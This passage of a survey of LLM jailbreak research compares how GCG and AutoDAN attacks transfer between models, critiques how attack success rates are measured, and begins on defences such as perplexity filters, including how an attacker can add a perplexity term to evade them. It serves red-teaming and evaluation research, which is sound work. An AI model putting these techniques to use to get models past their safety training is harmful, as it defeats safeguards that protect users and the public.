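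The layers involved seem to differ between models. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) added early exits to Llama 2 and Llama 3, so that each could answer after 15, 18 or 21 of its 32 layers. They ran GCG for 150 steps against each exit. On HarmBench requests, the success rate on Llama 3 rose from 4 per cent after 15 layers to 28 per cent for the full model, while on Llama 2 it rose only from 36 to 44 per cent.

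Najmuldeen and Mousavi conclude that Llama 3's weakness lies almost entirely in its later layers. But its first exit is also a much weaker language model than the full model, scoring 31 per cent against 62 on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing gives 25. Some attacks may therefore have failed because the exit couldn't write a harmful answer that the judge would recognise. Najmuldeen and Mousavi report that adding a suffix barely lowers the test scores, which shows that the suffix did little further damage, but the exit was already weak without it.

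### GCG on commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues tested transfer with their three multi-model suffixes, two optimized on Vicuna models alone and one on Vicuna and Guanaco models. They sent 388 new requests to five commercial models. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
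| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Ensemble | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The ensemble counts a request as a success if any of the attack texts works on it, so its 86.6 per cent on GPT-3.5 is not the success rate of any single text. For PaLM 2, even a single suffix had eight chances to succeed, because Zou and colleagues checked eight answers to each message. The 2.1 per cent on Claude 2 amounts to about eight successful requests.

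Joining the suffixes made the attack much more successful on GPT-3.5 but less successful on GPT-4. According to Zou and colleagues, GPT-4 more often failed to understand the long suffix and asked for clarification.

Other passages of the paper give different figures. The introduction reports success rates of up to 84 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A later summary gives 87.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 per cent for GPT-4. It attributes these results to suffixes optimised on Vicuna alone, but such suffixes reach only about 34 per cent in the table. The table is the safest source to cite because it states the number of requests and how the researchers counted successes.

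Zou and colleagues warn against concluding from these results that Claude 2 was simply a safer model. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image classifiers transfer especially well between a model and its copies. Claude's chat interface also seemed to screen messages before the model received them. Testing the first explanation would require suffixes optimised on a similar copy of Claude. Zou and colleagues did optimise suffixes on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's answers, and these transferred better than the others. But the paper reports the average over several commercial models, which doesn't show whether Claude itself became easier to attack.

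### Why longer searches can transfer worse

During the search on four models, Zou and colleagues repeatedly tested the current suffix on models not used in the search. In the first half of the 500 steps, the loss fell steeply and the transfer success rate rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the transfer success rate fell.

They see this as a sign of overfitting. A swap that greatly lowers the loss on all four source models probably exploits something that other chatbots share. Once the search has used up most of these swaps, it relies on smaller gains that may depend on peculiarities of the source models. Suppose a late swap lowers the summed loss on the source models from 0.50 to 0.45 but raises the loss on GPT-3.5 from 1.0 to 1.4. GCG keeps the swap because it computes the loss only on the source models.

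Zou and colleagues chose the suffixes with the lowest loss over the full 500 steps, so the ones in the table may not have been the best available. An attacker could stop earlier, but would need a model left out of the search to decide when.

### AutoDAN prompts on other models and requests

Liu and colleagues sent each evolved prompt, with its original request, to a model other than the one used in the search. In a separate test, they kept the model and combined each prompt with the next 20 requests in AdvBench. The table shows the percentage of answers without a refusal phrase. Where there are two figures, each is for one of the two possible source models.

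| Target model | Attack text | Found on another model | Reused on the next 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 14.0 and 13.7 | 30.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN, hierarchical | 73.7 and 72.9 | 81.0 |
| Guanaco-7B | GCG | 11.9 and 11.5 | 35.4 |
| Guanaco-7B | AutoDAN, hierarchical | 70.6 and 73.1 | 79.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 2.7 and 2.3 | 12.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoDAN, hierarchical | 6.3 and 6.3 | 28.1 |

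AutoDAN's evolved prompts transfer far better than GCG's suffixes between Vicuna and Guanaco. Some of this advantage comes from the handwritten starting prompt, which already works on about a third of requests to these models. Even AutoDAN's prompts rarely transfer to Llama 2. The source model makes almost no difference, so transfer seems to depend mostly on the target.

The set-up here put GCG at a disadvantage, because each suffix was optimised on one request and one model, while Zou and colleagues had optimised theirs on 25 requests and several models to make them transfer.

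Liu and colleagues also sent GPT-3.5 the texts they had found on Llama 2. AutoDAN's prompts succeeded 65.8 per cent of the time and GCG's suffixes 16.5 per cent. The handwritten prompt had almost stopped working on GPT-3.5, succeeding only 0.4 per cent of the time, so this time nearly all of AutoDAN's success came from the search. Even a reduced version of AutoDAN that started from a generic prompt reached 30.2 per cent.

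Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap with AutoDAN (Zhu). They optimised suffixes on Vicuna-7B alone and used them to attack GPT models hosted on Microsoft's Azure service. Their readable suffixes jailbroke GPT-3.5 on 66.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 16.7 per cent for GCG. On GPT-4, the rates were 29.4 and 0.0 per cent. Azure's filter for incoming messages stopped slightly more of the readable attacks than of GCG's, so it doesn't explain their higher success rates.

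### Do readable texts overfit less?

Liu and colleagues hypothesise that readable prompts transfer better because they exploit weaknesses that language models share. GCG uses one model's gradients to optimise the text token by token, which they think fits it too closely to that model. In support, they cite Zou and colleagues' observation that suffixes optimised on several models and requests tended to look more meaningful.

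The part about gradients is doubtful, because AutoDAN (Zhu) uses them too and its suffixes transfer well. Lower perplexity isn't enough to make suffixes transfer. GCG-reg, which adds a penalty for unlikely text to GCG, succeeded on only 12.2 per cent of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 5.0 per cent on GPT-4, about as low as plain GCG. Its suffixes are still gibberish, so meaning could matter even if perplexity doesn't.

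Unreadable suffixes can also generalise well if the search uses enough requests. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, GCG's suffixes worked on fewer unseen requests than the readable ones when the search used one request, but on more when it used 25.

Making a suffix for many requests may also help it transfer between models. *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (2024) tested GCG suffixes made on Vicuna against Mistral, another open model. Suffixes made for single requests succeeded 51 per cent of the time, while one made for many requests succeeded 88 per cent of the time, and 87 per cent on unseen requests. Success again meant only that the reply contained no refusal phrase, and some of the successes may reflect how readily Mistral complies without a suffix.

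Readability might also help transfer by limiting how far the search can lower the loss. A search restricted to sensible sentences can't lower it as far as one that can use any token, so it may stop before it starts fitting the source model's peculiarities. GCG's transfer also peaked partway through its search. Comparing readable and unreadable texts of the same length, from searches stopped at the same loss, would separate the two explanations. Existing comparisons control for neither loss nor length, and AutoDAN (Liu)'s prompts are many times longer than GCG's suffixes.

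Readable attack texts transferred better than GCG's when both searches used a single source model and, in most tests, a single request. The reason is unclear, and the advantage may shrink when GCG uses more requests and models.

### Universal across requests but not across models

"Universal" can mean that a text works on many requests or that it works on many models. Meade and colleagues tested both with GCG on 13 open models. They repeated the search on the combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco that Zou and colleagues had used, made three suffixes for each combination, and used Llama Guard to judge the answers. They measured how much a suffix raised the success rate above that of the plain request, counting any decrease as zero, so a model's compliance without the suffix did not add to the suffix's score.

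Some suffixes transferred to the open chatbots MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but almost none transferred to models trained on human or automated preferences between answers. The average gain was exactly zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and Starling. Optimising suffixes on preference-trained models didn't help. Suffixes found on the smaller Llama 2 chatbot failed on the larger one, and vice versa. Even when Meade and colleagues attacked the larger one directly, the average gain was only 4 percentage points, and two of the three suffixes never worked.

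Meade and colleagues don't think their results contradict those of Zou and colleagues. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they found little transfer to GPT-4. The two teams also summarised their results differently. Zou and colleagues reported the best of several suffixes, which shows what an attacker can achieve with a few tries, while Meade and colleagues averaged over three, which shows what to expect from one run. Meade and colleagues accept that suffixes that transfer to these resistant models may exist, but they found that GCG can't reliably produce them.

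GPT-3.5 is hard to fit to a simple rule about training, because OpenAI also trained it on human preferences, yet it was easier to attack. Its connection to Vicuna may be the reason. Meade and colleagues say little about the commercial models because they don't know what filters and instructions were used with those models or whether the developers had already patched them.

Transfer between requests was much more reliable. On models that had learned to refuse from example answers alone, suffixes optimised on 25 AdvBench requests worked at least as well on 25 others. They also worked on hate speech and controversial topics, which the search had not covered, but less well on one other set of questions. This fits the work on attention capture, since a suffix that draws attention away from the request may not depend much on what the request says, though it does depend on how a particular model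 distributes its attention.

A suffix that fails on a new model can still be a useful starting point for a search on that model. Liu, Xie and colleagues first searched on one model for a suffix that produced only the compliant first token, then continued on another model with the full target. When the search moved from Mistral to Llama 2, the final suffix succeeded on 28.9 per cent of test requests, compared with 19.5 per cent for an ordinary GCG search of the same total length. Using the full target on Mistral as well gave 23.9 per cent. The ability to get past the first word of a refusal therefore seems to be the main thing that carries over.

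This isn't transfer in the usual sense, because the attacker changes the text and needs white-box access to the second model. The gain also depends on the target. Starting from another model's suffix gave no consistent improvement on Mistral, which is easy to attack.

These transfer tests used models from 2023 and early 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence about current chatbots, especially since Zou and colleagues sent their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

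## How attack success is measured

On the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, published success rates for AutoDAN (Liu) include 66, 61, 13 and 4 per cent. All four may be accurate, because an attack success rate (ASR) depends on a good deal besides the attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common definition, which amounts to

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\big]$$

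Here $q_i$ is one of $n$ requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise. A request counts as a success if $J$ returns 1 for at least one answer within $K$ attempts. The target model's configuration, such as its system prompt and sampling settings, affects the answers being judged.

This definition counts requests rather than attack texts, so if an attacker sends 100 texts for each of 50 requests, the rate is out of 50, not 5,000. *HarmBench* instead defines the rate as the share of attack texts that work. If exactly one text worked for each request, the first definition would give 100 per cent and the second 1 per cent.

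### The requests

Many of the success rates in the earlier sections come from tests on AdvBench, the set that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. A language model wrote its 520 requests, and many of them overlap. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions.

The overlap makes universal suffixes look more general than they are. Zou and colleagues optimised each suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. A random 25 of the 520 requests have about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of the bomb requests, and another 100 would contain four or five more. Some of the "unseen" requests are therefore likely to be rewordings of training requests. Many later studies use a subset of 50 chosen to avoid duplicates, but three of those 50 still concern breaking into government databases.

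Many AdvBench requests are also for information that is easy to find. For *HarmBench*, one researcher ran short Google searches on 20 random AdvBench requests and found answers to half. HarmBench has 400 text requests and 110 with images. A quarter of the text requests come with context, such as a made-up person's details, and the researcher found answers to none of the 20 sampled from this group.

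Success rates were considerably higher on these contextual requests than on the others. They were low on another quarter of the text requests, which ask for copyrighted text, because the model counts as jailbroken only if it reproduces the actual text. A "HarmBench" success rate can therefore depend on which groups of requests a study includes.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) assembled 100 requests for *JailbreakBench*, including 55 new ones, and checked that they were all different and that a text answer could fulfil them. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, so researchers can check whether a model has started refusing everything about it.

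StrongREJECT, a set by Souly and colleagues, has 313 questions with factual answers that a person with internet access could write up within an hour. This makes answers easier to check and avoids publishing dangerous information, but a high score doesn't show that the model gave an attacker anything hard to find.

Some test sets include requests that a model has no reason to refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 "harmful" requests from a large study by Chu and colleagues. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The models complied with between 31 and 52 per cent of the full set without any attack, so an attack that had no effect would get the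 same score.

Success rates can vary greatly between sets of requests, even when the model, attack and judge are the same. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* tested GCG on AdvBench and on requests for harmful computer code. With GPT-4o as the judge, the success rate on Llama-3.2-1B was 40 per cent on AdvBench and 63 per cent on the code requests. The paper takes this as a sign that attackers can exploit reasoning. A simpler explanation is that some of the code has legitimate uses in security work, so models refuse it less firmly.

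### Refusal keywords

The keyword judge counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. It is quick and anyone can reproduce its results, but it doesn't check whether the answer is useful.

A keyword judge, which looks for refusal phrases, can misclassify replies from a chatbot that must refuse riddles. If an attack makes the chatbot reply "Clocks have two hands", the judge counts a success even though the attacker got no riddle, which is a false positive. If the chatbot writes "I'm sorry if you know this one already" and then tells a riddle, the judge counts a refusal, which is a false negative.

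Keyword matching can produce many false positives, as translation attacks show. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 AdvBench requests into four languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and sent them to three models. The average success rate was 96 per cent when measured by keywords, but 2.7 per cent when a language model scored the usefulness of the answers. The researchers read the 50 answers selected from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

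Punctuation can change the measured success rate. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) used a list of refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, so they missed refusals written with curly ones. Llama-3.1-8B appeared far less safe than Llama-3-8B, with attack success rates of 41 and 17 per cent. At least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's 250 answers were missed refusals. Counting those 49 as refusals lowers its rate to 21 per cent, so the apostrophe mismatch explains most of the gap.

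The measured success rate also depends on how many tokens the model generates. If a model begins with "Sure, here is" but refuses a sentence later, a study that cuts answers off after ten tokens counts a success, while one that reads further counts a refusal. *HarmBench* found that the number of generated tokens could change keyword-based success rates by up to 30 per cent, and fixed the number at 512.

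*The Resurgence of GCG* compared how a keyword test and GPT-4o scored the same attacks. It also introduced T-GCG, which adds simulated annealing to GCG. T-GCG draws both its shortlist of candidates and its next suffix at random, favouring lower losses, which is meant to help it escape suffixes that no single swap can improve. The shortlist draw becomes less random as the search goes on. The table gives success rates on AdvBench in per cent.

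| Model | Attack | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GCG | 93.3 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GCG | 68.7 | 39.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | T-GCG, better setting | 73.6 | 37.8 |

In every row, the attack success rate is about 30 points or more higher when measured by the keyword test than when judged by GPT-4o. T-GCG beats GCG by five points on the keyword test, but their rates under the GPT-4o judge differ by less than the paper's margin of error.

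The instructions printed in the paper give GPT-4o the answer without the request, so it can't judge whether the answer is on topic. The paper also doesn't check GPT-4o's verdicts against human labels.

### Judges that read the answer

A language model can judge an answer by its meaning, but researchers still have to decide what counts as success. HarmBench's judge is a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for the task. It counts any clear attempt to fulfil the request, even a wrong answer or a riddle that makes no sense, because the benchmark is meant to measure whether the attacked model's safeguards failed, not how capable the model is.

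StrongREJECT measures usefulness. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A response rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing gets 0.75 and 0.5 after rescaling, so its score is the average, 0.625. A refusal always scores zero.

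The average of these scores isn't a success rate. If ten answers all score 0.4, the average is 0.4, but with a threshold of 0.5 the success rate is zero. The rescaling also matters, because two ratings of 3 should give 0.5, but dividing each by 5 would give 0.6, which would be counted as a success.

The threshold for counting an attack as successful can affect the measured success rate more than anything else. Niloy and Rahaman's language-model judge rated 2.6 per cent of answers harmful, but 29.1 per cent harmful or partly harmful. They report the larger figure as their main result and say they chose this definition after seeing the data.

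### How well judges agree with people

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues tested six judges on 300 answers, 100 of them to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Three experts labelled each answer, and the majority label counted as correct. The experts agreed with one another about 95 per cent of the time, so no judge can be expected to do much better.

The published error rates are consistent with a set of 110 jailbreaks and 190 other answers. The last column uses these totals to calculate the success rate each judge would have reported. The success rate by the experts' labels was 37 per cent. All figures are percentages.

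| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 56.0 | 64.2 | 9.1 | 74 |
| GPT-4 | 90.3 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 40 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3 | 26.8 | 12.7 | 49 |
| Llama Guard | 72.0 | 9.0 | 60.9 | 20 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7 | 13.2 | 10.9 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B, custom prompt | 90.7 | 11.6 | 5.5 | 42 |

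The keyword judge would have doubled the measured success rate, and Llama Guard would have nearly halved it. The original PAIR tests and Meade and colleagues' transfer tests both used Llama Guard, so their rates may be too low.

These error rates depend on which answers are tested. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that Zou and colleagues' keyword judge wrongly flagged 23 per cent of unsuccessful attacks as successful, compared with 64 per cent here. The 100 harmless questions probably explain the difference, because a model usually answers them without a refusal phrase. If the keyword judge flagged all 100, it flagged 22 of the other 90, or 24 per cent.

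*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) compared existing open judges on 2,000 hand-labelled answers and also found HarmBench's classifier the most accurate.

Souly and colleagues asked five people to rate 1,361 answers produced with 17 jailbreak methods, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The keyword judge scored answers 0.48 too high on average. The GPT-4 judge from the PAIR paper was 0.15 too high, while HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's main judge were each about 0.01 too high.

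They then ranked the 17 methods by each judge's scores and by the human ratings. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.85 for StrongREJECT's main judge and 0.82 for HarmBench's classifier, but −0.39 for keywords, so methods that scored well on keywords tended to be rated poorly by people. Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that jailbreaks often make a model less capable as well as less likely to refuse. A translated or encoded request may get past the safety training but produce nonsense.

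The evidence from more recent models is mixed. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts agreed on 93 per cent of 700 answers, and three language models agreed with one or other expert on 89 to 97 per cent. But *MultiBreak* (2026), which tests attacks spread over several messages, found that two automatic judges gave success rates about 30 per cent apart for two of its models. A judge's agreement with people in one study is weak evidence that it will work on different attacks.

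### How the judge's errors change a comparison

If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the rate a judge reports for single answers will on average be

$$\text{reported rate} = \mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes.

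Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true attack success rate is 50 per cent for both models and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. On the first model, the judge counts 76 per cent of successful attacks and 16 per cent of failed ones as successes, so it reports a success rate of 46 per cent. On the second, it counts 90 per cent of successful attacks and 30 per cent of failed ones as successes, so it reports 60 per cent.

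Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Claude 2.1 had a way of responding safely that their judges often mistook for compliance. This rarely happened with other models.

A judge's errors can also vary between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that gibberish suffixes, such as those GCG produces, may confuse a model into giving answers that look harmful but aren't. In that case, a weak judge would overstate GCG's success relative to attacks that use readable text.

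Given the judge's two error rates, one can solve the equation for $\alpha$, but the rates must be measured on answers similar to those being scored. For example, applying the keyword judge's rates from the table above to the measured success rate of 93.3 per cent for GCG on Qwen2.5-0.5B gives a true success rate of 109 per cent, which is impossible.

### The number of attempts

If each attempt on a request has the same chance $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

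$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Allowing more attempts raises the measured success rate even when the attack is no better. An attack with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 99.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, because $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006.

This formula applies to one request at a time. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success for half the requests and no chance for the other half. The average is 5 per cent, for which the formula gives a success rate of 99.4 per cent after 100 attempts, but the actual rate is 50 per cent. The success rate of Best-of-N jailbreaking rises slowly because requests differ in this way.

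Some published comparisons give one attack far more attempts than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper by Huang and colleagues on Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. The attack drew eight answers under each of 49 settings and submitted the most promising of the 392 to the judge, while GCG got one answer from its final suffix. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot, Generation Exploitation succeeded 89 per cent of the time and GCG 31 per cent.

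If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attack has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would be fairer to give GCG 392 attempts too, using suffixes from different steps of its search.

They then repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment, drawing 49 answers per request at each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily with temperature.

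Two models can have the same success rate with one attempt but very different rates with 49. At one extreme, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the rate is 20 per cent with either one attempt or 49. At the other, every request has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, so the rate is 20 per cent with one attempt but nearly 100 per cent with 49. Raising the temperature moves a model from something like the first case towards the second.

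An attack that uses many attempts has to succeed more often than simply repeating the request. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, unchanged, from the smaller Llama 2 chatbot at a temperature of 2, and succeeded on 83 per cent of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues had tested reached 88 per cent with about 50 attempts, and most were below 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, and a model needn't refuse some of these requests, so repetition probably looks stronger here than it would on a better set.

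Nguyen and colleagues sampled repeated answers to the 50 AdvBench requests at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one answer per request, the success rate against Llama 2 was zero under every judge they used. With 100 answers per request, it was 100 per cent by keyword matching, 80 per cent by a trained classifier and 50 per cent by a language model using StrongREJECT's instructions. When they read the answers themselves, they put it at roughly 42 per cent.

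Repetition may not work this well everywhere. It reached only 7 per cent in Beetham and colleagues' test on Vicuna, perhaps because the sampling settings differed.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it will report a false success for about 40 per cent of requests after 50 failed attempts at each. At the 10 per cent rate GPT-4 had in the JailbreakBench test, the figure would be over 99 per cent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but a judge that works well on single answers can still be useless for picking the best of many.

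Ensembles, like the one Zou and colleagues used on GPT-3.5, raise the rate in a similar way. If four attack texts each work on 40 per cent of requests, and their successes are independent, at least one will work on 87 per cent of requests. Without independence, the share could be as low as 40 per cent, if all four succeed on the same requests, or as high as 100 per cent.

The number of attempts can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which puts the request into a fixed story template, with a method that repeatedly rewrites the request. On Vicuna, DeepInception scored 32 per cent with one answer, while rewriting scored 64 per cent with up to 25 answers. When each could use at most five answers, DeepInception scored 66 per cent and rewriting scored 16 per cent. This change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number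 of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

### Uncertainty from a small test

A test set is a sample of the requests an attacker might make, so the measured rate would vary with another sample. For $n$ independent requests and a measured rate $\hat{p}$, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 requests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is 60 per cent plus or minus 9.6 points, or roughly 50 to 70. At the same success rate, the margin is nearly 14 points with the 50 requests that many studies use, and about four with all 520 AdvBench requests. The true margin is probably wider because AdvBench contains many near-duplicates.

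The margin-of-error formula fails when the measured success rate is near zero, and with no successes it gives a margin of zero. An attack with a true success rate of 6 per cent would still produce no successes in 50 requests about one time in 20, so finding none doesn't rule out an attack that occasionally works.

The difference between two attacks' success rates carries the uncertainty of both. If one attack succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and the other on 50 of a different 100, the difference is 10 points plus or minus about 14. Testing both on the same 100 requests can give a much clearer answer. If the first attack succeeds on every request the second does and on 10 more, chance is an unlikely explanation. If only the first succeeds on 25 requests and only the second on 15, the difference is still 10 points, but chance could easily have produced it. Readers can tell these cases apart only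 if the paper publishes the result for each request.

Such intervals account only for the choice of requests, not for the judge's errors or the randomness of the search. Researchers can measure that randomness only by repeating the whole experiment.

### AutoDAN (Liu) measured again

The model's configuration is the hardest part to reconstruct from a published success rate. For example, later results for AutoDAN (Liu) on Llama 2 differ greatly from the original result.

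Liu and colleagues reported that AutoDAN succeeded against Llama 2 on 60.8 per cent of requests when judged by keywords and 65.6 per cent when judged by GPT-4. In *HarmBench*, the strongest attack on Llama 2 was GCG, which succeeded on 31.8 per cent of requests. AutoDAN's rate there was presumably lower, which would be less than half the original GPT-4 figure.

The two studies differ in several known ways. Liu and colleagues used AdvBench without a system prompt and judged answers by keywords and with GPT-4. HarmBench uses its own requests and classifier. Neither study varied these differences one at a time, so how much each contributes can only be inferred.

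The choice of judge is unlikely to be the full explanation. When Liu and colleagues had humans check GCG's answers, only seven in 12 of the successes that GPT-4 counted were real. If the same proportion held for AutoDAN, its success rate would still be about 38 per cent.

The table gives the success rates, in per cent, from Nguyen and colleagues' new run of AutoDAN on the 50-request subset of AdvBench. In the last column, the judge is Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions.

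| Model | Attack | Keywords | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | GCG | 34 | 4 | 18 |
| Llama-2-7B | AutoDAN (Liu) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 90 | 36 | 34 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN (Liu) | 100 | 4 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | GCG | 74 | 24 | 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | AutoDAN (Liu) | 86 | 16 | 46 |

AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 2 is 4 per cent, compared with 60.8 per cent in the original paper. Both tests took requests from AdvBench and used refusal keywords to judge success, so differences in the source of the requests or the type of judge can't explain much of the gap. Chance can't either, since two successes in 50 give an interval of roughly 1 to 13 per cent. The program itself seems to have worked, because it reached 100 per cent on Vicuna.

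The remaining possible explanation is the configuration of the model and the attack. A system prompt could well be responsible, since AutoDAN is known to be weak against robust ones. GCG's keyword rate in the new test was much closer to the 45 per cent that Liu and colleagues had measured. But Nguyen and colleagues don't mention a system prompt in their list of settings, so this remains a guess.

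Sampling may also matter. AutoDAN's search ends when a prompt gets one answer without a refusal phrase, but the model may still refuse that prompt when it answers again at a temperature of 0.8, as in the new test. To separate these causes, someone would have to send the same saved prompts to Llama 2 with and without a system prompt, at several temperatures, and have the same judges score all the answers.

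In the Vicuna rows, the two judges disagree about which attack is stronger. The trained classifier gives GCG a success rate of 36 per cent and AutoDAN 4 per cent, while Qwen3-30B gives GCG 34 per cent and AutoDAN 64 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check either judge against systematic human labels, so the table doesn't show which ranking is right.

### When two rates may be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first is that both rates estimate the same kind of quantity. They give the example of a medical trial, where nobody would compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A success rate from 392 answers and a rate from one answer also estimate different quantities, and more data won't make them comparable.

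To meet this condition, they recommend specifying the quantity before running the test: what counts as a success, which range of harmful requests the test should represent, and what the attacker can see, do and spend. Two rates with the same specification can be compared if they also meet the second condition, that the measurements are valid. The test requests have to represent the specified range, and the judge has to apply the definition of success with similar error rates in both tests.

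The conditions for a valid measurement also depend on the claim. If a developer only wants to show that a model can fail, one real example is enough, without a success rate. A claim that one search method is better than another also requires giving both methods equal resources. Sampling the same number of answers from the model for each method doesn't ensure this, because a GCG suffix tested with a single answer may have taken a very long search to find.

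Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues both list what a paper should report. Combined with the problems above, their lists suggest that readers need to know:

- which requests the researchers used, how they chose them, and how many the model answers without an attack
- the exact model, its chat template and system prompt, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer
- the attack's settings, the access it needs, and the computation and helper models it used
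- how many texts and answers each request got, when the search stopped, and how the researchers chose the answer that counted
- what counts as a success, with the judge's version, instructions and threshold, and its error rates against human labels for each model and attack
- how often the unchanged request succeeds with the same number of attempts
- the number of requests behind each percentage, its confidence interval, and how much the result varies between complete runs

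In Nguyen and colleagues' test, AutoDAN (Liu) succeeded on two of 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B. They sampled one answer per request at a temperature of 0.8 and used refusal keywords to judge success. This description still omits the system prompt, which may be the most important setting.

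## What defences do to the success rate

The search for a jailbreak text relies on three assumptions: the text will reach the model unchanged, the model will respond as it did during the search, and the user will receive the answer. A defence makes at least one of these false. Every defence also has drawbacks. In the extreme case, a chatbot could stop all attacks by refusing every message. Few published tests measure how many harmless requests a defence refuses, and many report only a loss of speed or answer quality.

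### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects any message whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, exceeds a threshold. Jain and colleagues tested one against GCG. They computed perplexity with the attacked chatbot itself and set the threshold at the highest value for any harmful request in AdvBench. The filter therefore lets them all through when they have no suffix. It detects unusual text rather than harmful intent, so the model still has to refuse these requests.

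A perplexity filter can miss a short strange passage in a long readable message, because perplexity is calculated from the average surprise per token. Suppose 90 tokens have an average surprise of 3 and ten have an average surprise of 10. The whole message averages 3.7, a perplexity of about 40, although the ten strange tokens alone have a perplexity of about 22,000. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which splits the message into chunks of ten tokens and rejects the whole message if any chunk's perplexity is too high.

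The basic filter blocked all GCG text on four of five chatbots and let 1 per cent through on the fifth, ChatGLM. The windowed filter blocked all of it on all five. But on average, the basic filter also rejected 6 per cent of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter rejected 9 per cent. On Guanaco, the windowed filter rejected 16 per cent. AdvBench requests are short, similar sentences, so a threshold based on them is probably too strict for real messages, which vary more. Jain and colleagues consider these rejection rates too high for a filter that blocks messages outright, and suggest using it to decide which messages need further checks.

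An attacker who knows about the filter can add a perplexity term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perplexity}}$$

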